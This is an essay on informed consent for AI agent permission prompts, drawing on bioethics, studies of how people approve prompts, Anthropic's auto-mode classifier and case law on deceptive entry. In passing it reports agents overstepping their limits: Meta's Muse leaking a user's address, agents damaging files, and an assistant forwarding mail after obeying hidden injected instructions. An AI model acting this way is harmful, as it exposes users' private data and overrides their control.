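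On this view, the wrong happens when the person is asked for permission, but a negligence claim requires harm. Under *Canterbury*, a patient must show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that a prudent person would have refused if told about it. An accountant whose mail sat unread on a server nobody had told her about would probably lose such a claim, though her permission may have been defective from the start.

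Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) instead treats consent as a waiver, and rejects the picture of it as information passing from one person's head into another's. Standing norms forbid cutting people open, reading their letters and spending their money, and someone who consents sets aside particular norms for a particular purpose. The person asking for consent must make clear which norms those are. In the abstract reprinted in Diversity Reading List's *Some limits of informed consent* (2015), O'Neill calls completely specific consent "an illusion". She argues that consent procedures exist to limit deception and coercion, and so should let people control how much information they receive.

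The waiver view suits AI agents because a provider can often say which protections a user is giving up even when it can't list everything the software will do. When the accountant connects the mailbox, she gives up the protections against others reading the firm's letters and writing in its name. Her prompt mentions the reminders but not that she is also opening her colleagues' mail. Even if the prompt named these protections, she would still need some facts, because she can't tell whether she is putting her clients' confidentiality at risk until she knows where the letters go.

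The asker may also have good reasons to keep some facts private. In *Permissible Secrets*, Lazenby and Gabriel (2017) explain when this is allowed in sexual relationships, and they think their account also applies to other kinds of consent. In their view, a person asked for consent has a claim to a fact only if it would be a deal-breaker for her and the other party has no sufficiently strong interest in keeping it private. The other party must also know the fact, or be responsible for not knowing it, and she must not have given up her claim. They think, for instance, that a house seller need not reveal deeply personal things she did in the house, even if they would put a buyer off.

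By this test, a provider may keep some things secret, including its employees' private lives and perhaps the details of its defences against hackers. Its wish for more customers is not a comparable interest, so it must tell people that it stores their mail. Bromwich and Millum add that a researcher who withholds a private fact must say that she is withholding something. Lazenby and Gabriel are more lenient, and allow even a small lie where silence would reveal the secret. The stricter rule seems right for a company, which can say that it is withholding details of its security without revealing them.

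Lazenby and Gabriel also argue that people who ask no questions give up their claim to be told facts that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected to matter. This excuses a new partner more than a provider, because a provider can study its users and learn what they care about. Users also can't ask questions through a prompt that has only two buttons.

### When nobody knows what the AI agent will do

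A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but an AI agent told to follow up on unpaid invoices decides which letters to open as it works. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that shares its user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, which the user might have preferred, but the first one already has the address. Asking for permission before every step is a poor solution because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading.

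Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar "scope problem" for personal data in generative AI. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might later say in that voice, such as a political endorsement. They conclude that this makes informed consent impossible. That conclusion goes too far, at least for AI agents, because medical research has long asked people to accept risks that nobody can list. In an example from Bromwich and Millum, a volunteer validly agrees to take a drug after the researcher admits that it may have unknown risks. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, an article on drug safety monitoring, a core obligation of consent in research is to communicate clearly both the uncertainties and the measures for preventing and limiting harm.

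The public also seems to accept consent based on broad information. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, a survey about donating eggs to research, respondents rated specific information somewhat higher but considered broad information enough for informed consent. With either kind, they thought it critical that the process fulfil the donor's own preferences about her eggs.

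Giving an AI agent access differs from joining a drug trial, where the protocol fixes what the researchers will do and mainly the effects are uncertain. An agent's actions are uncertain too, so telling the person "we don't know exactly what it will do" is acceptable only alongside a statement of what it cannot do. If the connection doesn't allow the agent to send or delete mail, the accountant can reasonably accept a much vaguer description of what else it might do.

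A provider can also disclose how often the AI agent gets this kind of task wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes adds little, like telling a surgical patient that wounds can become infected. The error rate for payment reminders would be useful, but only with a description of the errors. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* said that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages". Errors in two reminders out of a hundred are tolerable if they are typos, but not if the agent sends clients' tax records to strangers.

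The provider should also tell the accountant who else will receive the data and how the AI agent has misbehaved before. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a report that Meta's AI agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which led a buyer to his house. A provider that knows of such a case has good reason to expect later users to care about it, so withholding it is the kind of control that Bromwich and Millum object to.

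A prompt that included all this could go unread. Koch (2024) argues in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension* that American law encourages doctors to overwhelm patients with too much information because it considers only what doctors disclose. Whether people must also understand what they are told is a separate question, but the asker must at least put it in a form they could understand. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which proposes rules for AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends a spoken notice or a short standard statement in the local language over a long technical form.

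### Prompts that show commands

Current approval prompts can show a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. This was the case in 31 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents mishandling files or having flaws that could let them do so. In another group of 80 reports, some of which may overlap with the 31, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. People chose to publish these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often prompts mislead users. The stakes can still be high, since 40 percent of the harm was at least partly irreversible where the outcome was known.

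One user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file and got an approval prompt containing a dense script, with an option never to be asked again about one of the script's commands. It can be just as hard to tell what a shorter command will do. Approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code is in setup.py, which the user may never have seen. Often the agent can't reliably predict the effects either. In that case nobody is withholding information, and the failure is closer to that of Bromwich and Millum's researcher who should have found out the missing information.

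Software can sometimes let an AI agent try an action and show the user the results before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows the user which files would change, and applies nothing until the user agrees. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes had not been applied, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions. It can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so it asks the user before opening sensitive files. Similarly, an AI agent can draft emails for a person to send.

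### The mailbox request, rewritten

The two prompts below are invented, and so are the figures in them. The first is the sort of request the accountant saw:

> Allow access to the office mailbox?
>
> Reason: to find unpaid invoices and send reminders.
>
> Allow / Deny

A version that meets the reasonable-person standard might read:

> Connect the office mailbox?
>
> The assistant will look for unpaid invoices and write reminders to clients.
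>
> **What it can open:** every message, including your colleagues' mail and confidential letters from clients. We can't say in advance which ones it will open.
>
> **Where the mail goes:** to our servers and the company that hosts them. We delete our copies after 30 days and don't train AI models on them.
>
> **What it can do:** send mail in the firm's name. You can't take back a message once it has gone. The assistant can't delete mail.
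>
> **What has gone wrong:** in our tests, 2 in 100 reminders had the wrong amount or went to the wrong client. Twice this year, the assistant forwarded a customer's mail to a stranger after reading instructions hidden in a message.
>
> **Other options:** connect only the Invoices folder and have the assistant save drafts for you to send, or upload a list of unpaid invoices yourself.
>
> Invoices folder, drafts only / Whole mailbox / Don't connect

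The second prompt takes perhaps a minute to read, which is reasonable for a one-time decision that exposes eleven people's mail. It leaves out how the AI model works and the general warning that AI makes mistakes, since neither would help her choose. The most useful addition is probably the first button, which lets her get the reminders written without exposing the rest of the mailbox and catch a wrong amount before a client sees it.

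To also meet the particular-person standard, the provider would have to use what she has already told the AI agent and add a line to her prompt: "You said that only the owner should contact Hartley. If you connect the whole mailbox, the assistant could still write to Hartley by mistake."

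## How much must a person understand, and how much do they?

The accountant would need about a minute to read the rewritten mailbox request, and she may not read it. If she clicks "Whole mailbox" without reading it, she knows none of what she needed to know, even though the provider told her all of it. Her consent is then valid only if having a fair chance to understand is enough. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, partly because so many patients don't understand what their doctors told them.

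### The standard view and its trouble

Most codes of research ethics require researchers to tell a volunteer certain facts, and treat her consent as valid only if she understands those same facts. Millum and Bromwich, who devised the drug trial with risks A to D, call this the "standard view" in their 2021 article *Informed Consent*. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items that researchers must explain, and requires them to ensure that the volunteer has "adequately understood". On a charitable reading, she needs only a rough idea of the most common and most serious harms, not the exact odds of every harm.

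Many people who volunteer for clinical trials misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in trials, 29 percent wrongly believed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-four percent didn't recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Ordinary patients do little better. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of studies of patients' comprehension, describes patients' understanding of the basic components of consent as limited.

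The standard view implies that a good deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent and should stop until researchers can test every volunteer, but hardly anyone says so. In 2019 Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. The experts agreed on a list, then learned that a third of potential donors still didn't understand everything on it after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For each of several items, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to turn away a donor who didn't understand that item.

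The experts may have been unwilling to accept what the demanding view implies. That view has a serious argument behind it. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* holds that the basic meaning of informed consent is autonomous authorisation, and it is hard to see how someone can authorise a risk she has never heard of. But the experts may also have judged the donors correctly while holding a mistaken theory.

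### Consent to what?

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, think the theory is wrong and that a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. If she doesn't understand that she is giving consent, she hasn't consented at all. For example, if a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks the question is about the traffic, his "yes" doesn't permit the doctor to draw blood.

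Knowing what one is consenting to is harder to define, because any act has countless true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich hold that the person must know which of her rights she is setting aside. A patient who agrees to a blood test must know that someone will put a thin needle in his arm and take a little blood. He doesn't need to know the risks or the purpose, just as people can validly lend a car without knowing what the trip is for. Much of this understanding is unspoken, but a nurse who took two pints and said the patient had agreed to have blood drawn would be misrepresenting what they had both understood.

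Millum and Bromwich discuss a hard case in which Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy when his doctor asks to "insert a needle" into his arm. She means a gun needle, which is much wider than the kind used for blood tests. The consent form describes it accurately and she offers to show it to him, but he is squeamish and doesn't look. He would have refused if he had looked. Millum and Bromwich say that what he permitted depends on what each of them understood by "needle". If he took it to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the gun needle, even if it comes as an unpleasant surprise. If he took it to mean an ordinary syringe while she meant the gun needle specifically, they failed to communicate and he permitted nothing. If she meant medical needles in general and he thought of a syringe, he permitted only the syringe.

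This makes even a minimal requirement awkward for a provider that writes vague permission prompts. Suppose the provider uses "access to the office mailbox" to mean opening and copying any message and sending any mail in the firm's name, while the accountant takes it to mean looking for invoices and sending reminders. Both understand the phrase to cover looking for invoices and sending reminders, so she has permitted only those.

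Telling people about risks is part of the duty of disclosure, which Millum and Bromwich base on the wrong of controlling someone's decision by withholding what one knows. A person asking for consent can avoid that wrong even if the other person doesn't listen. But a researcher who explains a study in English to a man she knows speaks only Spanish controls what he learns just as much as if she had said nothing.

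Billy's doctors want to implant an experimental device in his brain to treat epilepsy. He stares out of the window during the explanation, skims the form and asks no questions. On this account, his consent may well be valid, because he realises that surgeons will open his skull and put something in. Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. They explain this by a separate professional duty to help people decide well, which is stronger when the person has more at stake, and they suggest sometimes testing what volunteers have understood. This explanation is plausible for doctors, but it is much less clear that a software company owes its customers such a duty. Without one, the accountant has less protection than Billy.

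### Dougherty's trapped refugee

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty asks for more than this. He imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic has three options. Pulling the refugee out at once carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers, who could do it safely, carries a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first. Propping up the structure with a beam would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, but the medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

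The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what the medic is proposing to do. The thumbs-up seems to count as valid consent under Millum and Bromwich's conditions. Dougherty thinks it doesn't, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other two options. The medic therefore can't use the thumbs-up to justify the move and must do whatever is in the refugee's best interests.

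Dougherty explains the case with two principles:

- An asker can't rely on consent that resulted from the asker's own failure to help the person decide, for example by leaving out a risk.
- An asker can't rely on consent if the asker knows that the person gave it because they were not in a good enough position to choose, even if that is nobody's fault. A good enough position includes knowing the major risks and benefits and the alternatives.

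He also thinks consent can be valid when people choose not to learn the details. We all tick boxes saying that we have read terms and conditions, "when everyone knows that we have not". If the terms are of reasonable length, he thinks our ignorance is our own responsibility and doesn't invalidate our consent. Someone who tries and fails to understand a side effect can still accept the risk, as long as they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. But nobody can take responsibility for a major danger they don't suspect, so the refugee can't waive the information about paralysis.

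Some duties to disclose don't affect consent. Dougherty's example is a politician who illegally conceals a donation and then accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would never have invited a friend of that donor. The politician has broken campaign finance rules but isn't trespassing, because those rules exist to inform the public, not to help people choose their guests. Similarly, a provider that fails to file a required safety report with a regulator has done wrong, but whether this invalidates its users' consent would depend on whether the rule was partly meant to help them decide whether to consent.

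### A fair procedure

Miller and Wertheimer defend a third approach in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). They think consent can be valid without much understanding if the asker treated the person fairly, and that what counts as fair depends on the risks.

PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer by the director of a research-ethics organisation, describes Miller and Wertheimer's main examples. In one trial, researchers compare two standard treatments for depression with similar risks and benefits. They explain clearly that chance will decide who gets which, but some patients still believe the doctor will choose what is best for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent, because they want to take part and lose nothing by it. In another trial, some patients get a placebo.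 A patient with the same mistaken belief could unknowingly miss out on real treatment, so the consent is invalid.

The model is also meant to be fair to researchers, who need to know when they may rely on a "yes" and can't be expected to examine every volunteer before a low-risk study. Contract law goes further. *Contract as Exchange* explains that agreement in contract law depends on what the parties said and did, not on what they privately thought.

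The tribute's author isn't persuaded. She thinks people should know, however low the risk, that they are in a study whose goal is general knowledge rather than their own care. The same objection applies to software. A user may have a claim to know that an AI agent is reading her calendar, even if she loses nothing by it.

### What people do with permission prompts

These theories differ most over people who were told what they were agreeing to but didn't take it in. Many software users were in this position well before today's AI agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied users of Android phones, which at the time listed an app's permissions before installing it. Most of the users paid no attention to the list, and very few could correctly answer a short set of questions about what the permissions allowed.

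An Android user saw that list once per app, but a programmer working with an AI agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of these prompts. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the same agent presents for whole tasks.

On its own, the 97 percent figure is weak evidence that users are careless. Most prompts are for harmless commands, which a user who read every word would also approve. The comparison with plans is imperfect, since people can reject a plan because they would have done the job differently. But it does show that the same users often say no when a question is about the work they asked for.

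Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because it put a dangerous command in front of people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

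The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People probably take more care with a real company's database. The experiment also can't separate testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and didn't see the danger. The drop over time suggests inattention, since people don't lose the ability to understand commands in an afternoon. But if people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would account for more of the later decisions, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It ran the same commands past an automated reviewer that it was about to switch on for customers, and the reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The reviewer stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the reviewer had let through. These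 limitations don't make the 13.6 percent figure wrong, but Anthropic was preparing to retire most of its prompts and had little reason to design a test that favoured them.

A survey by independent researchers supports this. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use AI coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Sixty-four percent often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and connected tools.

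Developers who were careful in general or knew the dangers didn't review their AI agents' actions much more closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving AI agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used the tools. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

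The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, its sample doesn't represent developers as a whole, and it can't show cause and effect. The researchers also say that approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. Still, the results count somewhat against the idea that users click carelessly because nobody has warned them. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of what had changed in the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. The researchers suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check, which a prompt showing only a command often doesn't.

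### What a reflexive click permits

Suppose the accountant's AI agent asks her permission for every step, and by late afternoon she has clicked "Allow" fifty times. In the fifty-first prompt, the agent asks to send the client files to an outside service for conversion, and she clicks "Allow" without reading it.

On the standard view she hasn't consented, since she understood nothing about the request. Her earlier clicks may not count as consent either, if she had already stopped reading. Many of those requests were to open an invoice or save a spreadsheet, and it seems excessive to say that the AI agent wronged her each time.

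The minimal view handles the routine clicks better. The accountant knows that she is giving permission and how to refuse it. She probably thinks she is permitting something like "the next ordinary step in chasing invoices". Dougherty discusses a similar case, in which someone agrees to a surprise. They usually have a range of possible surprises in mind and consent to anything within it, but if the surprise is a punch, they can fairly complain that they never agreed to one. On this reading, the accountant's click covers opening another invoice but not sending the client files to strangers. Similarly, many of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command had plausibly agreed to one more routine step, though the text on the screen described something else.

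A provider could reply, following Dougherty on unread terms, that the user chose not to read and is responsible for her own ignorance. That works for the mailbox request, which came once and took a minute. It works badly for the fifty-first prompt, because Dougherty limits the point to terms of reasonable length, and no one can reasonably give full attention to a hundred small requests while doing another job. She had also learned from the first fifty prompts that reading was a waste of time. If she wasn't paying attention because of the provider's design, her consent results at least partly from the provider's failure to help her decide.

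On the fair-transaction view, how much a person must understand depends on the stakes. Accepting a user's inattentive click is fair to her when the action is useful and she can undo it, just as it was fair to accept the confused patients in the trial of two standard treatments. Sending away client files is more like the placebo trial, because she could lose something important through a mistake the provider could have prevented. Under contract law, she would probably have to pay for the conversion service, but that doesn't determine whether it was right to send the clients' files out of the office.

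The three philosophical accounts all imply, or at least suggest, that her click is not enough for the outside service. They differ mainly on low-risk steps, where the answer matters less.

### Relying on clicks known to be careless

People are often blameless when they act on consent that turns out to be invalid. In Miller and Wertheimer's example, a man asks to borrow a neighbour's lawn blower. She hears "lawn mower" and agrees, though she would have refused to lend the blower. He does nothing wrong by taking it. Millum and Bromwich accept this but add that it still matters whether her consent was valid. If he had asked to keep the blower, she would have reason to ask for it back.

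The borrower is innocent because he doesn't know about the mistake. A provider that has measured how people answer its prompts knows more. It doesn't know that a particular user clicked without reading, but it knows that most testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, and that nearly all of them did after fifty prompts. It may also know how long each prompt stayed on the screen. If a user approves a ten-line command in half a second, the provider has very strong evidence that she didn't read it.

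Dougherty's second principle bars an asker from relying on consent that it knows is badly informed, when the missing information concerns major risks or alternatives. Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They write that researchers who keep communicating in ways they know don't work, when alternatives are available, risk controlling the volunteer's decision in a way that invalidates consent. They base this on studies showing how poorly volunteers understand what researchers tell them. Dougherty doubts that "control" is the right word. In his view, a researcher who hands out no information sheets because nobody reads them isn't controlling anybody, but has still failed in a duty to the volunteers. Whichever description is better, the asker can't rely on the person's consent if the failure explains why they agreed.

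The view that a fair opportunity is enough has more trouble. Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, imagines a volunteer who is willing to join a trial and has had a fair chance to learn about it, but doesn't want to know. It seems right that a researcher who knows this shouldn't enrol the volunteer. The demanding view explains why, but the fair-opportunity view has difficulty doing so because the volunteer had that opportunity.

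A provider can reasonably treat some careless clicks as consent, because its customers are adults and it has to be able to act on their answers at some point. If no careless click ever counted, nobody could safely offer an AI agent. But the provider doesn't need every click to count. Most routine steps need no separate permission, because asking someone to chase invoices already permits what chasing invoices ordinarily involves. The provider can therefore ask only about actions that are risky or outside the task.

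The provider can then look for evidence that the person was paying attention. Before an AI agent sends out client files, it could show the accountant which files would go and to whom, and have her pick the recipient from a list instead of clicking the same button she has been clicking all day. We don't yet know whether this would work. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that previewing an action's effects improves people's decisions and not just their confidence. But a provider that hasn't tried something like this can't say that careless clicks were the best it could get.

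### Automated review by default

Anthropic chose to have Claude Code ask users for permission less often. On 7 August 2026 it announced that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would run in "auto mode". A second AI system, called a classifier, then checks the AI agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

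Users who had never chosen a setting got a notice in the product, and those who had chosen a different one might be asked once whether to switch. Pinned settings stayed as they were, and anyone could change modes with a keystroke. Anthropic left the mode off for large organisations unless an administrator turned it on, to give them time to review the change, but planned to make it the default there too. In late October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week, which brings the change to people who don't write software, like the accountant.

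Anthropic has evidence that this protects people better than the prompts did. Besides the experiment, it compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

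A classifier can help protect the user, but it can't give permission on the user's behalf, because it doesn't own the files and nobody has appointed it to give them away. If it lets through an action that the user never wanted, its approval doesn't make the action permissible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver" and reports that when it missed dangerous actions, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. A good classifier estimates what the user has already permitted.

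That permission can come from the task or from a decision to use auto mode. If the accountant asks for reminders and the AI agent opens an invoice, she has permitted that in any mode, even without a prompt. Someone who reads a fair description of auto mode and turns it on has agreed to let the AI agent carry out a range of actions that she won't see in advance, much like the person who agrees to a surprise. She needs to know roughly what that range is and that the classifier makes mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that users write for themselves, summarises earlier research which found that current systems often make people choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review. A user who can't find out what the classifier lets through has less idea what she is agreeing to.

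Silence after a change of default is weaker evidence of consent. A user who noticed the message, understood it and carried on has arguably agreed, but one who dismissed it unread, as people often do, doesn't know she is permitting anything new, so her silence doesn't meet even Millum and Bromwich's minimal conditions. In her case, Anthropic applied auto mode as a safety measure on its own judgment. Dougherty's medic may also act on judgment alone, but only because the medic can't properly ask the refugee. Anthropic could ask each user one clear question before their first session in auto mode, as it was already prepared to do for some users who had chosen another setting.

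The change may have removed little real consent, since people so often clicked through the old prompts without reading them. Those who did read the prompts have the most to lose. They can switch the prompts back on, but only if they notice that they have stopped.

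## When does deception invalidate permission?

Someone who reads a request carefully can still be wrong about what she is permitting if the request is false. Suppose the accountant's AI agent tells her that it will open only invoices. She thinks it over and clicks "Allow", and the agent copies the whole mailbox to the provider's servers. Hardly anyone would say that she permitted the copying. Now suppose she knew exactly what the agent would do with the mail, but the provider falsely told her that two hundred other accounting firms used the product. Only three did, and she would have refused if she had known. Courts and philosophers disagree about whether a lie like that invalidates permission.

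### Lies about the act and lies about a reason to agree

Lawyers traditionally separate fraud in the factum, which is deceit about the nature of an act, from fraud in the inducement, which is deceit about a reason for agreeing to it. If a bank clerk tells a customer that a guarantee of her cousin's debts is a receipt, and she signs it, that is fraud in the factum. If a seller winds back a car's odometer and a buyer then buys the car, that is fraud in the inducement, since the buyer knows she is buying a car. Dougherty notes in *Deception and Consent* that "inducement" has to cover lies about any peripheral fact, not only lies about what the person stands to gain, or some lies would fit neither category.

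In contract law, a lie about what a document is generally makes the contract void if the signer had no reasonable chance to find out, while a lie about a reason for signing makes it voidable, meaning the victim can cancel it. The difference matters most to people outside the contract. If a swindler gets a car through a voidable contract and sells it to an honest buyer before the victim cancels, the buyer can usually keep it.

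Tort law gives less protection to someone who was lied to about a reason for consenting. If she let someone touch her or enter her land because of the lie, she often has no claim for battery or trespass, though she may have one for fraud. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies*, Posner (1995) repeats a textbook example in which a man promises a woman $100 for sex and pays with a counterfeit bill. He has not committed battery, but a man who hides a venereal disease has. So if the accountant signs up because of the false claim about two hundred firms, she may be able to cancel the subscription, but the AI agent's entry into the mailbox remains lawful.

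The traditional line has an obvious weakness because the nature of an act depends on how one describes it. Dougherty reports the standard objection from sexual ethics. If the act is "sex", a husband who says he is single has lied about a peripheral fact, but if it is "sex with a single man", he has lied about the act itself. The accountant's permission has the same problem. If she permitted "reading the mailbox", a lie about the purpose is peripheral, but if she permitted "reading the mailbox to chase invoices", the lie is about the act itself.

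### Meter readers and restaurant critics

Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, looked for a better way to decide when deception invalidates permission. In 1993 the ABC programme *PrimeTime Live* investigated the Desnick Eye Center, a chain of clinics that performed cataract operations, and sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients. The clinic sued for trespass, among other things. Posner accepted that it would never have let them in if it had known who they were, but ruled that they had not trespassed.

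Posner starts from cases where the law's answer seems settled. A restaurant critic who conceals his identity is not a trespasser, and neither is a false friend at a dinner party or a customer who lies to a car dealer about a lower price elsewhere. A busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, as is a competitor who poses as a customer to steal a firm's trade secrets. All of these people lied, so Posner concluded that lying doesn't distinguish the trespassers from the others. He asked instead whether the visitor harms the interest that trespass law protects, which is control over one's own property. The critic comes as a customer, which is what the restaurant owner wants, but the homeowner doesn't want strangers in the house unless they have come to do a job. ABC's testers entered offices that were open to anyone who wanted an eye test, recorded only their own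 conversations with doctors, and disrupted nothing.

Four years later, the Fourth Circuit applied this approach to a longer deception in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Two ABC reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, where they secretly filmed about 45 hours of meat handling and other work. The court found no case in which a lie on a résumé had made a new employee a trespasser as soon as she started work, and it refused to create one. But it upheld the trespass verdict because the reporters' permission to enter did not cover filming in areas closed to the public, against their employer's interests. Food Lion received a total of two dollars in damages for the trespass and the reporters' disloyalty.

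The ruling suggests judging a lie used to get an AI agent access separately from what the agent does with that access. The provider's false claim about two hundred customers resembles the résumé. If the agent then copies mail it had no reason to open, the copying may be wrongful even if gaining access was not.

### *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*

Kozinski (2004) applied these rules to electronic access in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*. Alwyn Farey-Jones was in a business dispute in New York with officers of Integrated Capital Associates. He wanted the company's email, so he told his lawyer, Iryna Kwasny, to subpoena its internet provider, NetGate. In American lawsuits, a lawyer can subpoena documents without first asking a judge, but must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient. Kwasny demanded every email that anyone at the company had sent or received, with no limit on dates or subjects.

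NetGate, which apparently had no lawyer, replied that the subpoena covered a great deal of mail. When Farey-Jones and Kwasny didn't back down, it offered them a sample of 339 messages, posted on a website. Farey-Jones and Kwasny read the messages without telling the other side. Most had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many were personal or legally privileged. After the opposing company's officers found out, a magistrate judge threw out the subpoena as "patently unlawful", found that Farey-Jones and Kwasny had acted in bad faith, and ordered them to pay more than $9,000 in legal fees.

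People at the company whose mail was in the sample then sued under several federal laws, including the Stored Communications Act, which forbids intentionally getting at stored messages without authorisation. The act exempts access that the email service itself has authorised. The trial judge dismissed the case because NetGate had authorised the access, and had done so freely, since the subpoena told it that it could object. (She was Maxine Chesney, who ruled against Perplexity more than two decades later.)

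The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of that claim. Writing for the court, Kozinski compared stored email to papers in a rented storage unit, and held that permission to read it counts only if similar permission would defeat a claim for trespass. He contrasted the false meter reader with the disguised restaurant critic, and asked whether NetGate's mistake concerned the "essential nature" of the access or something collateral. The mistake was essential, because NetGate thought it was answering a lawful demand backed by the courts when two private people were snooping. It didn't matter that NetGate could have objected, because deception invalidates consent even without pressure. Otherwise, Kozinski wrote, a hacker who used a stolen password could claim that the mail server had "authorized" the access.

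The court let the claim under the Stored Communications Act go ahead, upheld the dismissal of a wiretapping claim, and gave the plaintiffs another chance to plead a hacking claim. It did not find Farey-Jones and Kwasny liable. Kozinski admitted that the distinctions he borrowed are "fine and sometimes incoherent".

In *Theofel*, the company that stored the mail was deceived, and the mail's owners had not given permission. An accounting firm stores its clients' files in much the same way. If an AI agent gets those files from the firm by lying, *Theofel* suggests that the clients may have a claim as well as the firm.

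### *Baugh v. CBS*

Eleven years earlier, a trial court in the same circuit had reached nearly the opposite result in *Baugh v. CBS, Inc* (Smith 1993). Yolanda Baugh had called the Oakland police after her husband attacked her, and a crisis team from the district attorney's office arrived with a camera crew. According to Baugh, a crew member said that they were filming the team's leader for the district attorney. She agreed to the filming on condition that she would not be shown on television, and the crew member said "Okay". CBS then broadcast the footage on its programme *Street Stories*.

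Judge Smith assumed that Baugh's account was true and still dismissed her trespass claim. She found no California case requiring consent to be "knowing or meaningful", and held that consent obtained by fraud is still consent for the purposes of trespass. The crew stayed within Baugh's permission while they were in her house. Her condition was broken only when CBS aired the tape, after the crew had left. Smith let Baugh proceed with claims for fraud, disclosure of private facts and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

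Baugh would have a good case under *Theofel*'s test. She thought she was helping a public office make a film about its own work, but she was letting a television network record her on a very difficult day. Her mistake seems at least as essential as mistaking private snooping for a court-backed inspection. The two decisions applied different laws, so they don't formally conflict, but they treat very similar mistakes in opposite ways. The Fourth Circuit found more disagreement when it surveyed the case law. In New York, a reporter who used a false identity to pose as a patient could not rely on consent as a defense to trespass, though ABC's false patients in *Desnick* could.

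Smith's rule is clear, and the victim can still sue for fraud. But a fraud claim usually requires a loss, and an owner whose mail a stranger has read may have lost no money. The rule also depends on when the harm happens. A camera crew has to leave the house before it can broadcast, so most of the harm to Baugh came after the visit. An AI agent can read a mailbox and send the contents elsewhere in the same second, so a rule based on whether the visitor has left the premises doesn't fit that well.

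### Is a mailbox like a home or a shop?

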